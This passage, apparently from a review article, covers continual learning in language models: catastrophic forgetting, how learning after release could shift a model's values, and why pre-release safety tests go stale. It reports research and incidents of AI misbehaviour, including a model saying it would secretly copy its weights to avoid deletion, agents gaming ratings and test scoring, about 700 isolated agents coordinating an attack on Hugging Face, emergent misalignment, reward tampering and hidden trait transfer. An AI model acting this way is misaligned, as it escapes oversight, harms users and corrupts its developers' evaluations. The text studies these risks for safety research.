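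Joshi and colleagues then chose settings for both methods by the gain on the new task minus the loss elsewhere. On chemistry, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The methods were also nearly equal on tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation remained clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Joshi and colleagues also revisited the worst case of supervised forgetting reported by Chen and colleagues. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

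Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller step size and found that it could not reach the same performance, even with more training. The new result suggests that they searched too few combinations of settings. This is less of a problem for *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings and still found a large gap. Training a model on its own answers therefore probably helps, but by less than some published comparisons suggest.

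Self-distillation may also be more useful in deployment than in these tests, because it tolerated a wider range of step sizes. A system that updates itself every day can't easily repeat each update with several settings and keep the best one. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training itself, such as the size of the weight changes, that distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. They had to test the old skills to tell them apart, although three tests led to the same choices as the full set of nine.

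### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model can fail a test it used to pass even though the relevant knowledge is still in its weights. Some researchers call this spurious forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found most losses on tests where the model had to write something, such as a program or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests were comparatively stable.

*InstructReplay* (2026) attributes some of these losses to shorter replies. After fine-tuning on 9,600 questions with short factual answers, three models began to answer everything briefly. The median reply to a set of general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, and solutions to mathematics problems from 242 words to 42. One model, asked for a letter, wrote a single sentence. Models whose replies shortened more tended to lose more accuracy. A model that stops writing out its working may fail at mathematics problems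 even if it hasn't forgotten any mathematics. Replaying some ordinary replies during training may be enough to prevent this.

Lampinen uses similar evidence to argue that interference may not be a fundamental problem. In several experiments he cites, researchers could still read information about an earlier task from a network's internal activations after its performance on that task had collapsed. The damage was greatest near the output, so retraining the last layers restored the old skill fairly easily. He also notes that pretraining protects larger models more. However, Joshi and colleagues found catastrophic forgetting under some settings when they doubled the size of their model to 14 billion weights, although that is a small increase compared with the size of the largest models in use.

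In-context learning might also reduce forgetting. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk, Stephanie Chan proposed that training makes more targeted changes to a model's weights when the model can infer its task from context. If the model recognises a chemistry lesson, for instance, training might mainly change the weights it uses for chemistry. The abstract gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear.

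*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) offers some indirect support from small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits in stages. It measures how much information about the current task reaches the weights that a network uses for its prediction. A network needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits to distinguish five equally likely tasks. Of the eight methods tested, those with no such signal forgot substantially, while those with a strong one did not forget at all. A language model would have to infer the task from a conversation, which is harder. But if Chan is right, next-token pretraining helps to prevent forgetting because it gives the model its ability to learn in context.

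### Certainty about the next word

The methods that reduce forgetting mostly still train a model to predict tokens. Ordinary next-token training is in fact a special case of distillation. If the target P gives probability 1 to the word v that came next, every other term disappears and

KL(P ‖ Q) = 1 × log[1 / Q(v)] = −log Q(v)

which is the usual loss. Next-token training is therefore equivalent to distillation from a teacher that is always certain.

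That certainty may contribute to forgetting. Suppose "film" and "movie" would fit a sentence equally well, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the author happened to write "film", next-token loss pushes its probability towards 1, whereas a teacher that also gave each word 0.5 would not change the model. Over thousands of sentences, these updates could move the model far towards one author's habits without teaching it anything useful, much as arbitrary labels for even digits lead to the more distant solution.

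Padmanabhan and colleagues blame the next-token loss for the failure of earlier remedies. Their results support a narrower claim, that treating each observed token as the certain target contributes to forgetting. Split-context training still predicts the tokens of documents the model did not write, but it replaces the certain target with the teacher's probabilities. At the largest step size they compared, instruction-following scores fell 8.4 points with split-context training and 14.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning, which also taught the model fewer new facts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) puts more weight on the source of the text, arguing that forgetting is "not caused by maximum likelihood alone" but arises when training examples are far from what the model would produce.

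A developer could act on either explanation without giving up next-token prediction, but it is less clear how long the benefits would last. The self-distillation and step-size experiments used sequences of at most three tasks, whereas Dohare and colleagues trained their networks on thousands. A model that forgets very little could still lose plasticity over a longer sequence.

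## How learning after release could change a model's values

When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned models on new documents, the models mainly lost skills they had acquired in post-training. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, so an update that weakens a model's mathematics might also make it less likely to refuse such requests. A system that keeps learning could also acquire aims that its developer never intended.

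*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series by Rohan Subramani and colleagues, describes three ways that learning after release could change a model's values. An agent might train on material from its work that nobody has checked for bad influences. It might reflect on its own goals, reorganise them and save the result. Or a value acquired by one copy might spread to others through shared memory or shared updates. Most of the relevant experiments test the effects of training on unsuitable material. The claim that agents will revise their own goals rests mostly on argument, and the evidence on spread between copies comes from a few incidents that only resemble it.

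### Training on whatever the job provides

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, an agent would learn from whatever work its customers gave it. Subramani and colleagues compare this to an extra round of post-training whose objective is to do well at the job. People change under similar pressure. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spent the time, and a salesperson may get better at manipulating people.

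Cursor's Composer showed a mild version of this when it learned to exploit its reward. Subramani and colleagues also mention an agent that Wang and colleagues trained to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs of AI. Both agents learned bad habits within one job, which doesn't show that they would behave worse in others.

Training on harmless material can make a model less cautious in general. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after they had trained themselves. In one method, a model invents programming tasks and learns from trying to solve them. After this training, every model they tested responded safely to harmful requests less often, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, with tests every ten steps. After practising computer use, another agent carried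 out harmful instructions it used to refuse and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Qi and colleagues had already reported in a 2024 paper that fine-tuning could unintentionally make a model less safe. The self-training experiments are closer to how a deployed model would learn, because the models generated their own training data. But the result looks more like forgetting than a change of aims. Some of the models had started without the usual post-training, so they had less caution to lose than a commercial product would.

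### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. This did not happen when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

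The educational code was insecure too, so insecurity alone can't explain the effect. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people insecure code without telling them. A model can reduce its loss on these examples by learning to write insecure Python, or by becoming generally more malicious, which also makes insecure code more likely. Soligo and colleagues argue that training produces the broad change more easily, as Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowingly Wrong*.

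*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect, then extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

A deployed agent would rarely train on thousands of bad answers in a row. The bad answers would be mixed with ordinary ones, which seems to make misalignment less likely. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on a mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations. Only one model became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers to unrelated questions 18% of the time. The researchers credit the ordinary conversations with protecting the other five.

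However, mixing may partly hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, found that models trained on harmful data diluted with other data could pass general tests and still misbehave on prompts that resembled the training material. A deployed agent would see such prompts constantly, because its training material would come from its own work.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also cite experiments in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flawed rewards. These are probably more relevant to a system like Composer than the experiments on insecure code, because a model can find a flaw in its reward without a developer supplying any bad answers.

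### Facts that a model repeats without believing

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether false but harmless answers could have the same effect. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the worst level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time at the mildest level and over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model gave the training answers less credence.

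They then tried something closer to a routine update. They chose 12 facts about current events that the model already believed and taught it a false version of each in one of two ways. For the "instructed" version, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, then used its answers as training data. For the "immersive" version, they gave the model a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training.

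To measure what the trained model believed, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and scores how true a statement seems to be to the model. They calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true versions − average score of false versions) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated statements. Suppose the true versions of a fact score 1.5 on average and the false ones 0.5, and s is 0.8. The surviving belief is then 1.25, so the model's activations still favour the truth even though its answers now state the falsehood. A negative value would mean that the false version had replaced the true one.

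Among the models trained on instructed answers, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and usually made the surviving belief negative. Models trained on the true versions were no more misaligned than before. One explanation is that training a model to state things it represents as false trains it to be dishonest. In the experiments with graded wrong answers, dishonesty was among the traits that increased most in the model's activations.

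This could be a problem for continual learning, because a model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts its old knowledge from a false one. An agent might learn to recite a company's new prices while its activations still favoured the old ones. A safety filter would probably miss the problem, since the one tested flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact data set.

But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not train the model on any true fact that it disbelieved. They also did not train it on events after its knowledge cutoff, about which it might have no old belief to contradict, and they used only LoRA. Many real updates come with supporting documents, which makes them more like the immersive version. A correlation across 12 facts also can't show that surviving belief causes the misalignment.

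### Traits passed on in unrelated text

A model can even pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists may name the cat as its favourite animal.

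This resembles context distillation, so an instruction hidden in the teacher's document might affect the student's weights even if no practice question was about it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) notes that distillation can transfer more of a hidden trait than training on the teacher's text alone. In its experiments with misaligned teachers, the student changed in a direction determined by the teacher and by an amount determined by the data.

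The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. With a LoRA patch of the most effective size, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 1.0% with a much smaller patch and 22.0% with a much larger one. Even with the most effective size, the share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a patch.

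*Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. It reports a stronger version that still works when training changes all the weights. In this version, the teacher gets its trait from numbers added to its activations instead of from an instruction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds that students can also acquire new abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. It suggests that more complex forms of misalignment might spread in the same way, but does not test this.

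If agents trained on one another's work, a trait could spread without appearing in anything a person might read. But in these experiments researchers deliberately gave the teacher model its trait, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that accidental transfer would be unreliable.

### Frozen models with misleading memories

Keeping the weights frozen doesn't prevent an agent's behaviour from getting worse. Shao and colleagues also tested agents that learned by changing their notes or their workflow, meaning the sequence of steps they follow:

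| What changed | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on strategy from three rounds of software work | Refused harmful programming requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The same notes | Carried out harmful programming requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| A workflow tuned for programming | Refused harmful programming requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| The same workflow | Carried out harmful programming requests | 54.4% | 83.1% |
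| Hand-written records of past jobs and their ratings | Acted against the interests of users or the company | 0% | 71.8% |

The notes in the first two rows are the most relevant to a deployed learner, because the agent wrote them itself while doing ordinary work. It is hard to tell whether particular advice in the notes caused the harm, or whether any long text about solving programming problems would have made the agent more likely to solve one. The tuned workflow produced three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful. The workflow could therefore make the agent more dangerous without any change in the model's aims.

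The last row gives the results for cases in which past ratings rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a medical agent whose records favoured reassurance recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Shao and colleagues wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the 71.8% doesn't measure how often an agent would form such a memory by itself.

The same study also included a simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to use refunds to get good ratings. A single event was enough to change its behavior, whereas the models that trained their own weights had become less safe gradually.

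When the researchers told agents to treat their memories only as a reference, the rate of harmful actions in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. This suggests that part of the problem was agents relying too heavily on past experience, without any lasting change in their goals.

Agents can also preserve mistakes in the tools they build. In 25 tests, an agent could build a tool for one task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, for example by unpacking an archive without checking it for malicious file paths. An agent that keeps such a tool may repeat the mistake in later jobs, even if the mistake itself looks like careless programming.

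### Whether agents will question their goals

An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. This could lead them to care more about animals or, in an extreme form, to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

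Subramani and colleagues expect continual learners to reflect on their goals, but say that several other researchers disagree. Those researchers argue that an agent could think about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing, and that developers could try to build agents that don't question their instructions. Subramani and colleagues reply that working out how to achieve a goal often means asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so an agent would learn to question goals even if its developer wanted it to think only about methods. They concede that it is less obvious whether the agent would question its highest goals.

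Several things might lead a model to reflect on its values. Its goals could conflict, as when an honest answer would be unhelpful. It might face a situation in which people have no settled preferences. A new belief about the world could also undermine an old value. For example, an agent that cared about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness does not exist, then have to decide what to care about instead. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

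Until recently, a model lost any conclusion it reached about its goals when the conversation ended. A continual learner could save a rule such as "When honesty and helpfulness conflict, put honesty first", or a much worse one, and apply it in every later job.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) tested whether a new belief would change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents. The documents reported that, in 2027, a research consortium had found 11 advanced AI agents to be moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI agent that had stolen money from its user. It sided with the agent in 38% of its answers, compared with almost none before training. Putting a summary of the invented finding in the original model's context had a larger effect, so keeping new facts in notes would not necessarily avoid the problem.

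Another AI system then tested the fine-tuned model in longer conversations. When asked about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person, although the finding covered only 11 other systems. It also said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios it behaved much like the original model, even when it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, or make unauthorised payments to an AI system that complained of unpaid work.

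The new belief seems to have affected the model mainly when the conversation contained a cue related to the finding, such as the year 2027. Each scenario had only about five runs, and the invented documents were designed to be convincing. The study also measured behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the model's values had changed. As Juggins points out, a model that gives AI welfare more weight may have adopted a new value, or it may still value moral persons but have changed its belief about who counts as one.

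Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that developers will learn to give models a character strong enough to survive reflection and heavy fine-tuning. The workplace results are consistent with that hope, although they come from only one model. Emergent misalignment is evidence that character training was not strong enough in 2025, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour broadly.

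They also argue that some changes in values would be desirable. If a developer released a model with a moral blind spot, reflection might help the model correct it. But nobody can reliably predict where such reflection would lead, and the model might consider a change an improvement when almost everyone else thought it was terrible.

### Values that spread between copies

A change in one agent would matter more if other copies learned from that agent. Subramani and colleagues expect copies to share memories or weight updates, because learning the same lesson separately would be inefficient. Several Claude Code agents working from one instruction file are an early example of this sharing.

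Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that dangerous values could have an advantage in spreading this way. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to future copies, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task does not. If one agent in a large group acquired such an aim, and the notes it left in a shared memory increased the number of agents with that aim by 10% a day, there would be about 117 of them after 50 days. If other agents ignored the notes, or someone deleted them, the aim would not spread.

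Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", AI personas that have already spread by persuading users to recreate them in new chats and to post instructions online for invoking them. This shows that a persona can spread without any shared memory, though only with people's help.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spread a plan among themselves and broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Juggins compares the board to a continual-learning system. The incident shows that harmful behaviour can spread through a shared store of text, but the agents may have been sharing methods for a task they already had, without changing one another's values.

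Subramani and colleagues generally prefer agents to store what they learn as text, because people can read it. But they acknowledge that an agent whose personality and experience are all in a few text files can reproduce itself more easily, because it can copy those files into another agent's context without stealing any model weights.

### Tampering with the reward

A reader of the article by Subramani and colleagues objected that it left out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Silver and Sutton's imagined fitness assistant, for example, could tamper with its user's step counter. The reader thought continual learners were likely to do this because current models already exploit flaws in their rewards.

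According to the reply, the article should have mentioned wireheading, though it is less central than some of the other risks. A model could gain control of its reward during ordinary training before release, and a continual learner would not necessarily have access to its reward. However, continual learning makes wireheading more likely, because a developer might give the agent control of its reward, or the agent might learn enough about how the reward works to take control.

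METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. A model with frozen weights might benefit from this knowledge while it had access to it. If a model also trained on its score, successful tampering would raise the score, and the next update would make tampering more likely.

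## Why a test before release no longer describes the system in use

Developers may not catch a change in a model's values after release, because they do most of their safety testing beforehand. They freeze the weights, run benchmarks, and have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The results are useful to customers only because customers receive the same model that the developers tested.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says developers have a last-mover advantage because their safety work is the last thing to change the model. They lose this advantage if the system keeps learning, though how quickly depends on what the system can change.

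### From a single conversation to new weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system after turn t of session s by its internal state zₛ,ₜ, which can include the conversation so far, stored notes and the weights. The system gives answer y to input x with probability

p(y | zₛ,ₜ, x)

In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same question has the same range of likely answers for every user on every day. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning at which this is no longer true.

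At the first level, the system learns only within its context window. Accuracy can fall as a conversation gets longer, and a persistent user can sometimes get the model to comply with a request it had refused. Testers can partly account for this by holding long conversations themselves, because every new session starts from the same state.

At the second level, the system has a memory that lasts between sessions. Two customers who start with identical assistants will have different ones after a month, so a test run with an empty memory shows only how the assistant behaves on the first day.

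At the third level, the weights change too, so clearing the memory no longer restores the system the developer tested. Cursor's five-hour training cycle comes close, although the company still releases each version deliberately and could test it first.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the third level with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Three things might happen over the next six months:

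- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have good reasons, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually leads to a satisfied user, and it refuses less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously there than in ordinary use.

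The testers' report would then describe a model that nobody was using. The essay says such a report has a "half-life". CodeBot is hypothetical, but the second possibility has some experimental support and is less speculative than the third. Shao and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests after training themselves on harmless programming tasks.

Monitoring after release doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers usually adjust their monitors to the behaviour of the released version. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, such a monitor may raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure.

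### Testing the course of learning

Ideally, testers would examine a system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. They propose studying its behavioural trajectory instead, meaning how its behaviour changes over time.

The internal state is too large to track directly, and states can't be compared between different systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise behaviour in a profile, bₛ,ₜ, which lists capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). At release, CodeBot's profile might include a 30% success rate at exploiting a set of security holes and a 99% refusal rate for malware requests. Three months later, those rates might be 45% and 90%. The profile leaves out specific facts and tools, although a stored password or a new permission can matter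 a great deal in one situation.

Evaluation then has two goals. Landscape characterisation identifies the profiles a system could reach and estimates how likely each is in ordinary use and how easily an attacker could push the system into a bad one. Trajectory forecasting predicts one deployed copy's profile some number of steps ahead.

For the first goal, testers would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. The inputs could follow a script, come from simulated users who react to what the system does, or depend on what the system explores. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's reflections. At regular intervals, the testers would switch learning off, measure the profile with ordinary tests, and switch it back on.

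These runs would also supply training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would contain the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile testers measured afterwards. The monitor would learn to predict that profile from the state and the interactions. For example, it might estimate a 20% chance that a particular copy of CodeBot will refuse fewer than 95% of malware requests by next month. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that about one in five of its 20% predictions comes true. It should also flag copies that are becoming harder to predict.

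### Early demonstrations

Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built such a sandbox or monitor. Their one example of a predictive monitor concerns learning within a context window. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed an 8-billion-weight model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character.

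They treat each example as evidence about which character the model should play. The probability of an in-character answer follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bN^(1−α)))

where N is the number of examples, a reflects how inclined the model was to play the character at the start, and b and α describe how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose a is −6, b is 1 and α is 0.5. The probability is then about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A tester who stopped at 4 examples would see almost nothing wrong, but someone who knew the curve could predict the sudden change.

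Across five characters, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. This is impressive, but the task was easier than the one Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind. Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards or away from each character by varying amounts. They tested the formula on amounts they had not used to fit it, rather than using the beginning of a conversation to predict the later part. Every example also pulled the model in the same direction, whereas months of ordinary work would not.

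An experiment on memory comes closer to a sandbox. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave office assistants a long series of harmless tasks, such as about 4,000 interactions at an imaginary medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they took a copy of the memory and tested it with the same 40 requests, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They calculated

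q(ℓ) = (requests with a violation caused by memory after ℓ interactions) / (all test requests)

A violation counted only if the assistant answered safely without its memory but unsafely with it, and the unsafe content came from that memory. In one case, the memory included a summary that put severance payments for European staff at £15,000 to £25,000. When another employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

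The comparison without memory was essential for telling whether memory caused the violations. When an assistant worked through the real emails of an Enron employee from the 20 months to August 2001, violations accumulated with or without memory, because the emails themselves became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

Violations generally increased as the memory grew, even when the test requests stayed the same. They reached 30% to 50% in the imaginary workplaces for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent material. These rates overstate the danger in normal use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble for at least one design. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

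Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that uses what the assistant has retrieved to predict whether its next answer will be a violation. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in a university registrar's office. Its combined scores for accuracy and coverage imply that only about half of its warnings were right in the medical practice and about two in five in the registrar's office. Because it predicts only the next answer, it could stop a bad reply but wouldn't show how the assistant's behavior would change over time.

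After each update to a driving system's weights, *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares the system with the version originally deployed. It counts the situations that the system used to handle but now fails, and reports the stage with the worst result. This could reveal a dangerous intermediate version even when the final one performs well. However, driving is a much narrower job than a general assistant's, so testers can more easily decide what to measure.

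### Small differences and several destinations

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two possible obstacles to their own proposal. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies differ by an amount δ₀, the difference after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the difference doubles every day. Two copies that are 0.1% apart on some scale will be about 100% apart after ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only another ten days. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they understand the underlying equations well.

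The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it tends to settle into. Which one it reaches depends on its initial state and its later experience. A coding assistant might settle into checking its work carefully if its early users reward that, or into hiding mistakes if they reward speed. Feedback can then make the pattern harder to change.

A sandbox test could easily miss a rare attractor. If 300 independent runs all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 10,000 bad endings among a million deployed copies. Even this estimate assumes that the sandbox resembles real use, and an attacker would look for sequences of inputs that the sandbox had not covered. A test can also be too short. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to get good ratings by giving refunds had behaved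 well for about 50 rounds, so a 40-round test would have missed the change.

A test can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging copies, or reveal another attractor with one bad ending, but no finite set of runs can rule out either. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both are plausible but do not measure either in a language model. They say researchers should find out how common these problems are, and developers should prefer learning methods that make them less likely. There may be a trade-off between the two, since a system that seeks out novelty could be harder to predict, while one that avoids surprises could get stuck in a bad pattern.

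The memory experiment is mild evidence that the assistants' behavior is not chaotic. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of past interactions, the increase in violations mostly remained, so what the assistants had stored mattered more than the order. However, one design's violation rate fell substantially after a full shuffle. The rates are also averages over 40 requests, which can change smoothly even when individual answers vary a lot.

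### Many copies with long histories

Even if trajectories are predictable, testing them could take an enormous amount of computation. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) noted that testing after every update, instead of after every task, makes the computation grow with the number of updates. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day. If a full set of tests took one machine an hour, 30,000 machines would have to run constantly to keep up.

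Testers could examine a sample of copies or test less often, but they would also need realistic histories. Subramani and colleagues accept that a developer could probably generate a memory as large as one from months of work. They report Alex Mallen's argument that it is harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in such a memory. For example, an assistant might give advice in March, the customer might act on it in April, and the result might change what the assistant stores in May. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replaying a fixed series of tasks, so their assistants' answers couldn't affect later tasks.

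According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a test that uses a ready-made history shows whether an agent can find and use old information, but usually not whether it can learn something new from experience. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) says that most tests also assume a fixed set-up, although owners replace the model behind a memory or move the memory elsewhere. This complicates the plan to keep models frozen and pass their notes to each new release, because a developer can't test a new model with every customer's old notes.

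A model that is tested frequently might also learn from the tests or their results, and get better at passing them without getting any safer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues prevented this by testing read-only copies of the assistant's memory. A developer could do the same with a copy of the weights, but would also have to keep the results out of later training.

### Dangerous knowledge acquired later

Developers also try to make models safer by removing dangerous material from pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering. This filtering should protect a frozen model well, because a user would have to supply any dangerous information the model never learned.

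In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they answered questions about it well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the context window. A system that reads such a passage could therefore use the filtered information without any change to its weights.

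Another defence, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped models from using such passages, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with one of these passages, and a continual learner might have both. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could often use the same tool directly, so the model might add little.

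More recent results suggest that filtering may be weaker against fine-tuning than *Deep Ignorance* implies. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of a pretraining collection and trained a model with about a billion weights on the rest. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical research, the model predicted medical research text as well as one trained on the full collection.

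The two studies used different subjects and measures. Predicting medical prose depends partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can probably learn faster than the facts needed to answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest fine-tuning settings for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate.

Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence: after every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. The fine-tuning needed rose about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little harm to general abilities. An agent that trained on 30,000 tokens of medical text a day would pass the first threshold in four days and the second in about ten weeks. The defence would give a developer more time to notice the learning, but wouldn't prevent it.

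Filters on what a model learns after release could help too. Subramani and colleagues warn that an attacker could supply dangerous material a little at a time. A company that offers fine-tuning can now inspect a customer's whole data set before training, which makes a pattern easier to spot. Subramani and colleagues expect filtering before release to remain useful for shaping a model's early tendencies, even if it no longer keeps knowledge out of the model.

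### Alignment training for one fixed model

Chan argues that alignment training, like testing, assumes a static model. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests is a large and expensive part of training, and Chan says developers can't repeat it every time a model changes. Cursor's short training cycles suggest that developers can repeat small rounds of reinforcement learning often, but those rounds teach a programming assistant to please its users and don't repeat its whole alignment training.

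Chan's examples of what can go wrong come from ordinary fine-tuning. In one, a researcher trained GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on a small collection of web text, and the model went back to behaving much like one that had only been pretrained.

Chan thinks a few existing methods might still work. Classifiers can check inputs and outputs during use, and probes that read a model's activations can do nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. But a probe trained on one version of the model may become less accurate as the weights change. Metamorphic testing checks a relationship between answers instead of comparing each answer with a fixed key. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Testers could keep using such a check even if the correct answers had changed since release. She says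 that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that they probably won't be enough.

Chan thinks the problem would largely disappear if researchers solved continual learning in the right way, since a model that kept its old abilities might keep its alignment too. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of beliefs as a web, in which new experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but rarely those near the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan asks whether a model could hold its basic values near the centre and still learn freely at the edge. Existing methods for preventing forgetting might help protect those values, but they would be equally effective at protecting bad ones.

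## What would keep a learning model under control

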